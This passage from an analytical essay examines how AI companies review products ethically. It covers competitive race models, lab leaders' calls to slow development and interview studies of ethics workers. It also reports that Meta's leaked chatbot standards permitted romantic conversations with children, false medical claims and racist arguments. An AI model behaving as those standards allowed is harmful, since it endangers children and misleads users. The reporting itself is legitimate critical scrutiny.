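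In its best-known refusal, Google announced in December 2018 that it would not offer a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through important technical and policy questions. Google gave up a chance to compete with Amazon and Microsoft, which were already selling such services, but it lost no existing income because it had not yet sold one itself. It later offered a much narrower tool that recognizes celebrities in professional media and is available only to approved customers.

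After an ethics review, Twitter removed an algorithm it had used since 2018 to choose which part of a photo to show in a preview. The algorithm predicted where people would look first. In 2020 users posted examples in which it seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Twitter's ethics team, which the company cut in 2022, compared the algorithm's choices across pairs of faces. In May 2021 the team reported a 4 percent difference from equal treatment in favor of white people over Black people, and an 8 percent difference in favor of women over men. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and Twitter began showing ordinary photos in full. The change affected a feature that a great many people saw every day, but it cost Twitter little because nobody paid for the cropping and showing the full photo was simpler.

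The refusal to supply face recognition for police patrols is better evidence of authority, because Microsoft turned down a willing customer. Microsoft (2021) describes what is probably the same decision, involving a California police department's body-worn and dashboard cameras. The refusal protected drivers, who had no contract with Microsoft and no say in the deal. But face recognition was already controversial in 2018, and Microsoft was publicly asking for laws to regulate it. A scandal might have cost the company more than one local police contract was worth.

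### What the published decisions leave out

The companies chose which of these examples to make public. According to Microsoft's training page, reviewers "at times" advised teams not to proceed with a project. If that happened five times in 1,900 submissions, the procedure is mostly a source of advice, but 200 times would make it a much stronger check. An annual count would help a good deal. Microsoft could publish, without naming any customer, how many cases reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions or refused, and how many the teams withdrew.

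Outsiders often found the problem first. Academics and activists criticized the face service long before Microsoft acted, and Twitter's users noticed the cropping. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text systems from across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft conceded that its testing before release had not accounted well enough for differences in how people speak, and it hired a sociolinguist to help. Most of these products predate Microsoft's current procedures, and the company wrote the lessons of the speech case into its 2022 Standard. But companies chose these examples themselves, and in each one review before launch had missed the fault.

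Independent evidence on the newer procedures is mixed. The review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues finds more formal roles and committees since 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that more organizations are adopting responsible AI policies, but concludes that responsible AI work is not keeping pace with their deployment of AI. This finding covers many organizations together, so Microsoft or Google could be doing better than most.

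### Meta's chatbot standards

Another objection is that reviewers can follow the procedure and still approve something harmful. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and describe a child in terms that showed the child was attractive, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

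Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent its questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with children, but kept some others that Reuters had asked about. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the removed passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that it should never have allowed such conversations. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

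This is a hard case for the companies' view because Meta had much of what that view recommends. It had written rules that applied across its chatbots, several departments had examined them, and staff could consult them while building and training the systems. The approvers may have read the examples about children and accepted them, or they may have signed a very long document without noticing them, which would better fit Stone's word "erroneous". Either way, the sign-off did not protect anyone, and because the rules covered the company's chatbots generally, the mistake could affect more of them than one product team's bad decision would.

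A stronger ethics team, the critics' usual remedy, might not have helped either, because the company's most senior ethicist was among those who approved the standards. The content of the rules matters at least as much as who applies them. Microsoft's recent policy on "sensitive interactions", for instance, which covers much the same kind of product, requires teams to prevent human-like behavior in chatbots and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people.

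A defender of written standards could reply that Meta's document recorded both the rule and the departments that approved it, whereas an informal decision would have left no trace. That helps anyone inside the company who wants to correct a mistake, but Meta removed the passages only after Reuters had obtained the document and asked about them.

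## The view that competition decides how much review is done

A third view holds that the amount of review depends mostly on conditions outside the company, whereas critics and companies mostly argue about what happens inside it. Suppose a company sincerely wants three months of review before it releases a product, then learns that a rival will release something similar in one month. If it waits, it may lose customers and investors to a company that reviewed less, and the public will get the less reviewed product anyway. So it cuts the review to a month. On this view, the character of its leaders matters less than how close its competitors are and which rules apply to all of them.

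This can happen even when every developer is trying to act responsibly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that they will probably still disagree about what is safe, in which case the developer with the fewest doubts sets the pace for the others.

### The race model

The best-known formal version comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

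- Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
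- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*, and one team lowers its own by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the risk rises to 80 percent.

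What the teams know also matters. With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At *e* = 1, a team that is 0.8 ahead keeps a safety level of 0.8, and a team that is 0.1 ahead keeps 0.1. Teams that can't tell how close the race is have less reason to reduce safety.

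Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which is a large part of what it is meant to explain, but a review that finds a fault at the idea stage can save time. The model also concerns a single catastrophe that hurts the team responsible along with everyone else. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts job applicants, so its maker has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model. On the other hand, the maker also has less reason to rush, because it doesn't lose everything by releasing the tool a month after a rival.

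### Two companies and a penalty

Two companies and some invented numbers are enough to illustrate the basic logic. Each company either reviews its product fully or cuts the review short, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company.

| | B reviews fully | B cuts review short |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 7 |
| **A cuts review short** | A gets 7, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

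If B reviews fully, A gets 5 by doing the same and 7 by cutting its review short. If B cuts its review short, A gets 2 by reviewing fully and 3 by cutting short. A therefore does better by cutting short whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 3, although each would have got 5 if both had reviewed fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading labs.

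Now suppose a regulator takes 3 points from any company that cuts its review short. If the rival reviews fully, cutting review short earns 4 points instead of 7, while full review earns 5. If the rival cuts its review short, doing the same earns 0 instead of 3, while full review earns 2. The penalty makes full review the better choice in both cases, even though neither company has become more ethical.

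A fine's effect depends on both its size and the chance of getting caught. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, a fine of 3 costs them 1.5 on average. A company that cuts review short then gets 5.5 if its rival is careful, compared with 5 for being careful itself. If its rival is careless, it gets 1.5, compared with 2 for being careful. A weakly enforced rule could therefore leave one careful company and one careless one. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over several rounds with a similar chance that an unsafe developer is exposed, after which nobody uses its products.

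Repeated competition can keep both companies reviewing fully even without a regulator. Suppose each company reviews fully until the other cuts its review short, then does the same in every later round. The first to cut gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each round after that, so each does better by reviewing fully if they expect to keep competing for a while. This requires each company to see how much the other reviews, which outsiders rarely can.

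There is some experimental evidence that people respond to a race in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a "safe" choice moved a player forward one step. An "unsafe" choice moved the player one and a half steps but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players chose "unsafe" more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices.

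That fits the third view quite well, with two reservations. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed, and they found these patterns only by exploring the data afterwards. Players who chose "unsafe" in the first round, before seeing their opponent do anything, also tended to choose it later, so something about the players themselves also mattered, even if it wasn't their attitude to risk.

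### Lab leaders who accept the argument

Leaders of the big labs have made versions of this argument for years. In its Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that other developers would leave out some of the safety limits OpenAI applied, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023).

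In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down together, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

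That September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, within the previous week.

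The usual argument for a safety-minded lab to keep competing, even if competition forces labs to cut corners, is that it has to stay at the frontier to have any influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the hoped-for effect a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that a careful lab publishes, and they copy its practices to avoid losing staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This works best for the company in the lead, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

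Labs do sometimes copy one another's precautions. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and within days Altman said OpenAI would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the evaluators' role as verifying, reporting and helping assess. This is a much smaller burden on a lab than a late release.

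It is unclear whether rivals copy a careful leader's precautions more than they try to catch up with it. Players in the experiment took more risks when they were behind, which suggests that a careful leader could make its rivals more reckless. The argument is also convenient for a lab that wants to keep going, because the lab can use it to justify matching any rival's speed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but thought the company was "trying its best".

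### Companies that behaved differently

Companies under the same competitive pressure made different choices during the rush of chatbot launches in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that competition doesn't decide everything. By Bove's account, Twitter cut its ethics team, while Microsoft dissolved one team but kept its Office of Responsible AI. Meta moved most of its responsible innovation staff into product teams, and Google denied that it had cut back. Twitter's change of owner probably explains its cuts better than the chatbot race does, since Elon Musk had just bought the company and was laying off thousands of people. Companies also have different amounts to lose, since a faulty release may hurt one that sells to hospitals more than one that sells advertising.

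Anthropic gave a more direct counterexample on November 30, 2026, when it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, so the delay risked disappointing new shareholders. However, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had described Anthropic in September as currently winning the race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a lead can be careful. A similar delay by a lab that was losing would be much stronger evidence that character matters.

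*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. If all three follow a common rule that cuts this share to almost nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 6 percent. If only one lab cuts back that far, its rivals reduce their share from 50 percent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. One lab's restraint achieves about 27 percent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. Gan presents the inputs as an illustrative scenario and doesn't estimate the real risk, so the exact figure means little. But the result is less bleak than the two-company example, because the rivals also cut back somewhat.

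Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a lab halt its research on new capabilities, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other lab joins it. In the two-company example, a company that tries this against a careless rival gets 2 instead of 3 for as long as the trial lasts. If the rival follows, both get 5. The company therefore loses fairly little by trying, unless a few months' delay would lose it the race for good.

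US antitrust law might prevent labs from agreeing to pause together, as Felstead (2026) warns, and Amodei has asked for a waiver.

### The race as an excuse

Critics reply that "the race" is a convenient excuse. Karpf accepts that competition makes harm more likely but argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation affects what is profitable for companies. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in September 2026 that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite.

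The two-company example suggests a way to test this complaint. An effective penalty raises both companies from 3 to 5, so a company that believes it is stuck in such a race should want one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued in June 2026 that "democratic governments", rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Those efforts count against the company's sincerity, although it could support regulation in general and still think a particular bill was bad.

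Foreign rivals complicate the test because a US penalty doesn't bind a Chinese lab. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against pausing at all because "the Chinese won't pause". This is a serious argument about the most capable models, where a foreign lab might take the lead, but it's a poor explanation for skipping two weeks of fairness tests on a photo-cropping tool. The race looks more like an excuse the more a company uses it to explain cuts to reviews that would barely have delayed anything.

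### Where the three views differ

All three views can explain why a company closed an ethics team or reviewed a product late, so one such event is weak evidence for any of them. Their predictions differ more clearly over several years and across several companies. Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy is evidence about whether companies keep written promises, and new state and EU laws will show whether legal requirements make a difference.

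| | Subordinate by design | Part of product development | Decided by competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When review happens** | Late, even when no rival is close | Early, and it stays early under pressure | Early when the company has time, late when a rival is about to ship |
| **Who can say no** | Nobody, unless refusal is cheap or avoids a scandal | Reviewers inside the launch process, sometimes at real cost to the company | Reviewers on paper, but executives overrule them when a refusal would lose ground to a rival |
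| **What survives cuts** | Principles and public statements | The reviews and their powers, even if the central team goes | Whatever doesn't slow releases, with rival companies making similar cuts at about the same time |
| **Whether written promises hold** | Vague ones do, and companies drop or reinterpret the expensive ones | Mostly, because the company has built them into its tools and approvals | Until keeping one means falling behind |
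| **Whether law changes any of it** | Companies lobby against it, then comply on paper | Only a little, because companies already do most of what it requires | A great deal, if it binds every serious rival and the penalty exceeds the gain from cutting short |

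## What people who do ethics work in companies report

Outsiders can rarely watch an ethical review, so researchers have mostly interviewed the people who do the work. These interviews are the main independent evidence of when product teams first went to ethics workers and who overruled whom.

The earliest studies often found no procedure for ethical review. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published one of the first in 2019, based on interviews and a survey of people who build machine learning systems. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers Holstein's study and 160 others, report that many practitioners in this early work had never tested a system for fairness. Teams often reacted only after outsiders had found a bias, and some developers discovered one "by happenstance". In 2021 Bogdana Rakova and colleagues studied the organization rather than the tools. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat,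 Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarizes their findings: decision-making was weak, nobody was accountable for it, and projects were chosen haphazardly.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four of the 25 had no ethics role, and the researchers included them to learn how colleagues see ethics workers.

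The study calls ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs". Sociologists use "institutional entrepreneur" for someone who tries to replace an organization's established practices with new ones. Ethics entrepreneurs had to do this mostly by persuasion, because their companies gave them little authority. Dave (the study uses pseudonyms) would find out who had the most influence on a product team before deciding whom to invite when he presented results. Ayesha had to remind engineers about the work without reminding them too often.

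Ethics staff worked closely with teams that cared about possible harm and sometimes gave up on others. This is a serious flaw in a review system, because a team with no interest in possible harm may well need review the most.

Ali and colleagues identify three barriers, one of which is that companies prioritize launches. Few coworkers were hostile, and Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said teams simply felt pressure "to get this thing out". But Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that when an ethical problem threatened a launch, sometimes no vice president would take the ethics team's side.

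Siva, a director with no ethics role, told the researchers he had never needed the fairness team because each product team had its own standards, the company reviewed launches, and a small team could not audit everything. He said ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticized that company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva's point about the small team is a good one, and companies also make it when they defend moving review into product teams. But he may have rarely heard about ethical issues because people did not report them to a director, rather than because the products had few.

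Metrics are another barrier, because companies judge teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, studied whether it should add friction to its AI products to make them more responsible. To persuade anyone, he needed proof that the company would lose more money without the friction than with it. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there, so the product stayed as engaging as possible. The comparison favored engagement from the start, because the company tracked engagement and mostly didn't track harm to people elsewhere.

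When one ethics worker recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80 percent or 85. Often neither the law nor the research specified a score. Ethics workers therefore spent time designing measures for things that may not be measurable, time they could have spent fixing products.

Constant reorganisations are the remaining barrier. James thought they came from a belief that a company can experiment on its structure as it does on its website, keeping any change that slightly improves the metrics. As managers came and went, he could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Formal authority would probably survive reorganisations better than persuasion does, because a new product manager would still need any compulsory approval.

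### Why the risk falls on individuals

If no rule requires a team to stop, somebody has to suggest stopping. Dave, who started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the person who noticed a serious problem just before or after a launch. He would then have to become a whistleblower, with no protections that he knew of. He added that the people who have to tell a team to cancel a launch are often too junior to make that decision.

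Speaking up can also damage a career in less dramatic ways. Companies promote people for meeting deadlines and improving metrics, and raising an ethical objection may make both harder. Sam said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on", because the process had no place for it. Engineers who dislike voluntary advice will probably complain about the adviser, because there is no rule to complain about, as there is with a compulsory security check.

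Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up. Ayesha, a Black woman, said she had to stay diplomatic in an engineering culture that accepted tearing people down. The sample, which was 60 percent men and about half white, is too small to compare groups. The fear was widespread, though. Four people refused to be recorded, and others hesitated to be quoted directly.

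### Why teams reach review so late

Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought most of the anger that product teams feel about late objections would disappear if they went to ethics review early. Gabriel said the question to ask was why a team had gone to ethics review "so late in the game".

Ali and colleagues suggest decoupling as the explanation, but there are also more mundane reasons. Reviewers may not know that a product exists. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had belonged to an ethics team with its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so the team had to find products to work on. Another said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Product teams also plan in periods of two weeks to three months, which leaves little time for slow remedies such as collecting new data.

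Ethics workers adapt to being consulted late. One interviewee, who found that product teams nearly always considered ethics at the end, concentrated on fixes that were still possible then. This is sensible, but it could make the problem worse, because a product team that sees ethics staff offer only small, late fixes has little reason to consult them earlier next time.

Some employees don't believe responsible AI concerns them. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) report one of the few studies in which researchers watched the work. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours, mostly in meetings, at a technology organization that wanted to introduce responsible AI everywhere. Its governance team had written templates, step-by-step instructions and training courses. In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible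 AI came up only once, in passing. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organization made her.

Another team completed its assessments afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. So a completed form is weak evidence that the review happened early, unless it has a reliable date.

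Nahar and colleagues then tested whether better examples would help, in an experiment with 29 practitioners. Some read vivid stories, written by an AI system, about unexpected harm from products like their own. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the elevator traps the disabled employee who depends on it. Those who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. So at least some of the indifference seems to come from how companies present the subject. But the experiment measured attention, and thinking about harms in a study is much easier than postponing a launch because of them.

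### Minimum viable ethics

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people based in the United States who had recently worked on ethics at one of eight technology companies. Some of these companies already had formal procedures, so the researchers could ask what happened after a company set them up.

At the more advanced companies, named people had to approve a product at each of several stages before release. One such process began as voluntary, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, and became compulsory once leadership backed it. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers could require essential changes before release, while slower fixes waited for a later version.

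This is good evidence for the companies' view. The people describing these reviews were anonymous and often critical of their employers, so they had little reason to flatter the companies.

The interviewees had much more control over measuring harm than over getting it fixed. A product team can add a measurement to its other numbers without changing its plans. A fix may take engineers away from other work, remove a feature or delay the release, and the product team decides whether to accept that. One ethics team got its fairness metric built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but a member of the team said that getting people to act on the metric was a separate problem. Many interviewees did not know how product teams had weighed their findings.

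The starkest account came from an applied scientist who joined a major launch to reduce its possible harms. The product would ship in three months, and the scientist was told to do their best but that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Three months was fairly long compared with other deadlines described in these interviews, so the scientist mainly lacked authority.

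The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them, while the product team saw the ability to handle them as an exciting feature to sell. The product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. The scientist still did not want a veto, and said product managers should make the final decision because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several other interviewees also saw their role as providing information.

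Many of the study's most damaging examples come from this scientist, including the estimate that product teams left to themselves choose "band-aid" fixes nine times out of ten. That figure is one person's impression, though the general pattern has wider support.

"Minimum viable ethics" is a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Ahlawat and colleagues use it for ethics work that has shrunk to what fits the company's existing priorities. Ethics workers won changes with three arguments:

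- **The law requires it.** This worked best. One interviewee said that a lawyer who cites a regulation will "override any amount of executive disgruntlement".
- **It makes the product better.** A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is harder to sell.
- **There is a crisis.** During elections, unrest or a scandal, ethics teams could intervene more heavily, and some of their measures led to lasting projects.

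Work that these arguments didn't support usually had to wait. A manager working on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near future and the cost to the product was high, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". An engineer wanted to promote local civic content, but the product team objected that such a "little sliver of content" would not advance its main goals. Another interviewee had worked on explaining the company's systems to users until the team switched to legal compliance, and felt that the work now served the business rather than users.

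The critics predicted almost exactly this, that reviewers would succeed where a harm threatened a lawsuit, a scandal or a worse product, and fail elsewhere. The successes could still be genuine. Many interviewees sincerely believed that a fairer product was a better one, and a fix helps the people it protects whatever argument was used to get it approved.

The interviews took place while companies were competing to add generative AI to their products, and a few people said their companies were investing in new capabilities without investing similarly in ethics. Two said that people inside the company already knew about some problems that dominated the news after a release. Some defended releasing anyway, arguing that nobody could foresee every problem and that the company needed to see how people used the product. Because the interviews all took place within one hectic half-year, they can't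 show how much better review would have been in a calmer period.

Who owns the product seems to matter a great deal. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study of anti-trafficking systems includes an organization that built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so they required no account, added a quick-exit button and made each session reset after two hours of inactivity. Safety was a large part of the product's purpose, so nobody had to persuade a product team with other goals to accept it. In the same study, someone who worked on commercial software for checking supply chains said that "we still need to drive revenue first".

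### More procedure, but still little priority

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2025 and found real improvement alongside many of the old complaints, so interviews from 2022 and 2023 may be only partly out of date.

| Area | Improvements, mostly since 2023 | Problems that people still report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts | Severe understaffing and insecure jobs |
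| Fairness testing | Established procedures, some of which start when a team defines the problem | Deadlines that allow only surface-level checks |
| Documentation | Part of some employees' performance targets | Paperwork for compliance, often with no clear owner |
| Software tools | Regular use of toolkits that test fairness or explain a model's output | Users who misread the results |
| Outside opinions | Help from users and specialists in testing | Users usually arrive after the main features are final |

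Some of the evidence for improvement is fairly strong. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two unrelated groups, as some of the surveys do.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Companies assign engineers and data scientists to model development first, and managers spend their hiring budgets on products. Leaders often resist ethics work that would cost money or delay a launch. Staff make up the shortfall by working beyond their formal roles, which leads to burnout, and some of their colleagues avoid the field because other work comes with more support. The problem is worse at start-ups, because they are trying to survive and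 usually have no dedicated team.

A company can add ethics procedures and still give them low priority, for example by hiring a specialist but allowing that person only two days before launch. Complaints may even increase as employees become more aware of ethics, because someone who has learned what a proper fairness test involves will notice when there is no time for one.

All 120 papers mention the problem, but several may describe the same few employers, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies have it. Readers also can't tell from it whether the problem is shrinking, because Deng and colleagues don't give the share of papers for each year.

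The practitioners in these studies had four main ways of winning support: reducing the effort involved, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers wanted the work, and citing present or future regulation. The first three depend on the company's interests, and according to some of the papers, appeals to profit tend to produce superficial compliance. Regulation could help even before it took effect, because companies that expected scrutiny began to write policies and create jobs.

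### How far the interviews can be trusted

There is reasonably good evidence that review comes late. People in different jobs at different companies complain about it, and what Nahar and colleagues saw in meetings fits those complaints. The evidence also consistently suggests that most reviewers can only advise, but some can require changes, especially where a law or a compulsory release process supports them. How often reviewers lose disputes is much less certain.

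Self-selection could bias the results in either direction. At most about one in six of the people Ali and colleagues contacted gave an interview. The others may have been content with their jobs, or had the worst stories and the strictest non-disclosure agreements. Ali and colleagues also told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which invites complaints. Several of the people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study lost their jobs before or after the interview. They were perhaps freer to talk, but also more likely to be bitter.

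Most of the accounts come from ethics workers rather than the product teams they negotiated with. An ethics worker who lost an argument may not know that the product team had a good reason for its decision, or that it later fixed the problem another way.

Many of the researchers have ties to the industry. One of the four researchers on Ali and colleagues' study worked at Google Research, and five of the nine on Deng and colleagues' review work at Microsoft Research. Neither publication is flattering to the industry, so these ties do not seem to have determined the conclusions, though they may have influenced which questions the researchers asked. The lead researcher on *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of a workshop with eight employees, was also their company's AI Governance Officer. The company checked the manuscript for confidential information but, according to the study's ethics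 statement, did not review or edit the findings.

The research is also heavily Western. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the American share (US participants in 130 of the 161 papers in one passage, 38 percent in another), but only nine papers included anyone from Asia. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is one exception to this neglect. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI by attacking it, or who work closely with those who do. It found that organizations resisted or sidelined the work, and that some risks to vulnerable users stayed invisible until after release. More than half of the interviewees had been doing the work for less than a year, so they could not describe long-term change. But similar complaints under a different legal and political system suggest that the causes are not purely American.

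Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers study people as they work. Companies treat much of this work as confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) cites confidentiality as one reason fieldwork is so difficult, and relied on 22 interviews with people who attack language models to find their faults. Even Nahar and colleagues, who gained access, could not record the meetings and saw little of the work outside them.

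Anonymity makes people more willing to talk, but it also prevents anyone from checking their stories against a company's records. The scientist with three months before launch worked somewhere with well-defined procedures, which could describe several large companies. It would be unfair to attribute the story to Microsoft or Google, but their published procedures don't rule out that it happened at one of them.

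Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves a product change that exceeds its own limit for bias. A company that has built the bias measure into its testing system could do this quite easily. If the count was near zero, reviewers would probably have real authority, provided the limit was demanding.

Researchers know least about ethics work at the companies building the most capable models. Most of the papers in Deng and colleagues' review concern older kinds of machine learning, and the review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that still need study. These companies move faster and face higher stakes, so their ethics workers may well have different problems from those described by ethics workers at social media and business software companies in 2023.

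## Google's dispute over its own ethics researchers

A dispute at Google in 2020 and 2021 left much better evidence than anonymous interviews provide, because the people involved used their names and several of their emails leaked. Researchers on Google's Ethical AI team had written a paper criticizing large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google was then building these models into its search engine. It ordered its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it, and within three months both of the team's leaders were gone.

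The paper did not go through Google's product review process. The dispute was about whether researchers paid by a company to look for harm may publish criticism of a technology the company is investing in.

### The Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 to work on bias in AI. Google had just published its first paper on fairness in machine learning, which managers had delayed for months while they debated whether to discuss discriminatory software in public, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). Mitchell's first paper at Google, on detecting smiles equally well in people of different races and genders, required several rounds of meetings with lawyers.

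Mitchell formed the Ethical AI team in late 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. The team grew to about a dozen people, including sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. Their main job was research, and they influenced products mostly by persuasion. One member spoke quietly with an engineer about Gmail's suggested replies, which tended to assume that engineers were men, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the feature. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for such fixes herself because engineers were often unavailable to do it.

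The team also invented model cards, short documents that describe where a model works well and where it fails. It helped persuade Google to restrict face recognition to its celebrity tool, even though this cost the company potential revenue.

Google's other responsible AI teams had closer ties to the business than the Ethical AI team did. In September 2020, 40 employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two of those other teams attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics.

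### What "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued

Language models, which learn to predict words from huge amounts of text, were growing quickly. The larger version of Google's BERT, from 2018, had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models were getting too big. The paper mostly reviews earlier studies and contains no new experiments.

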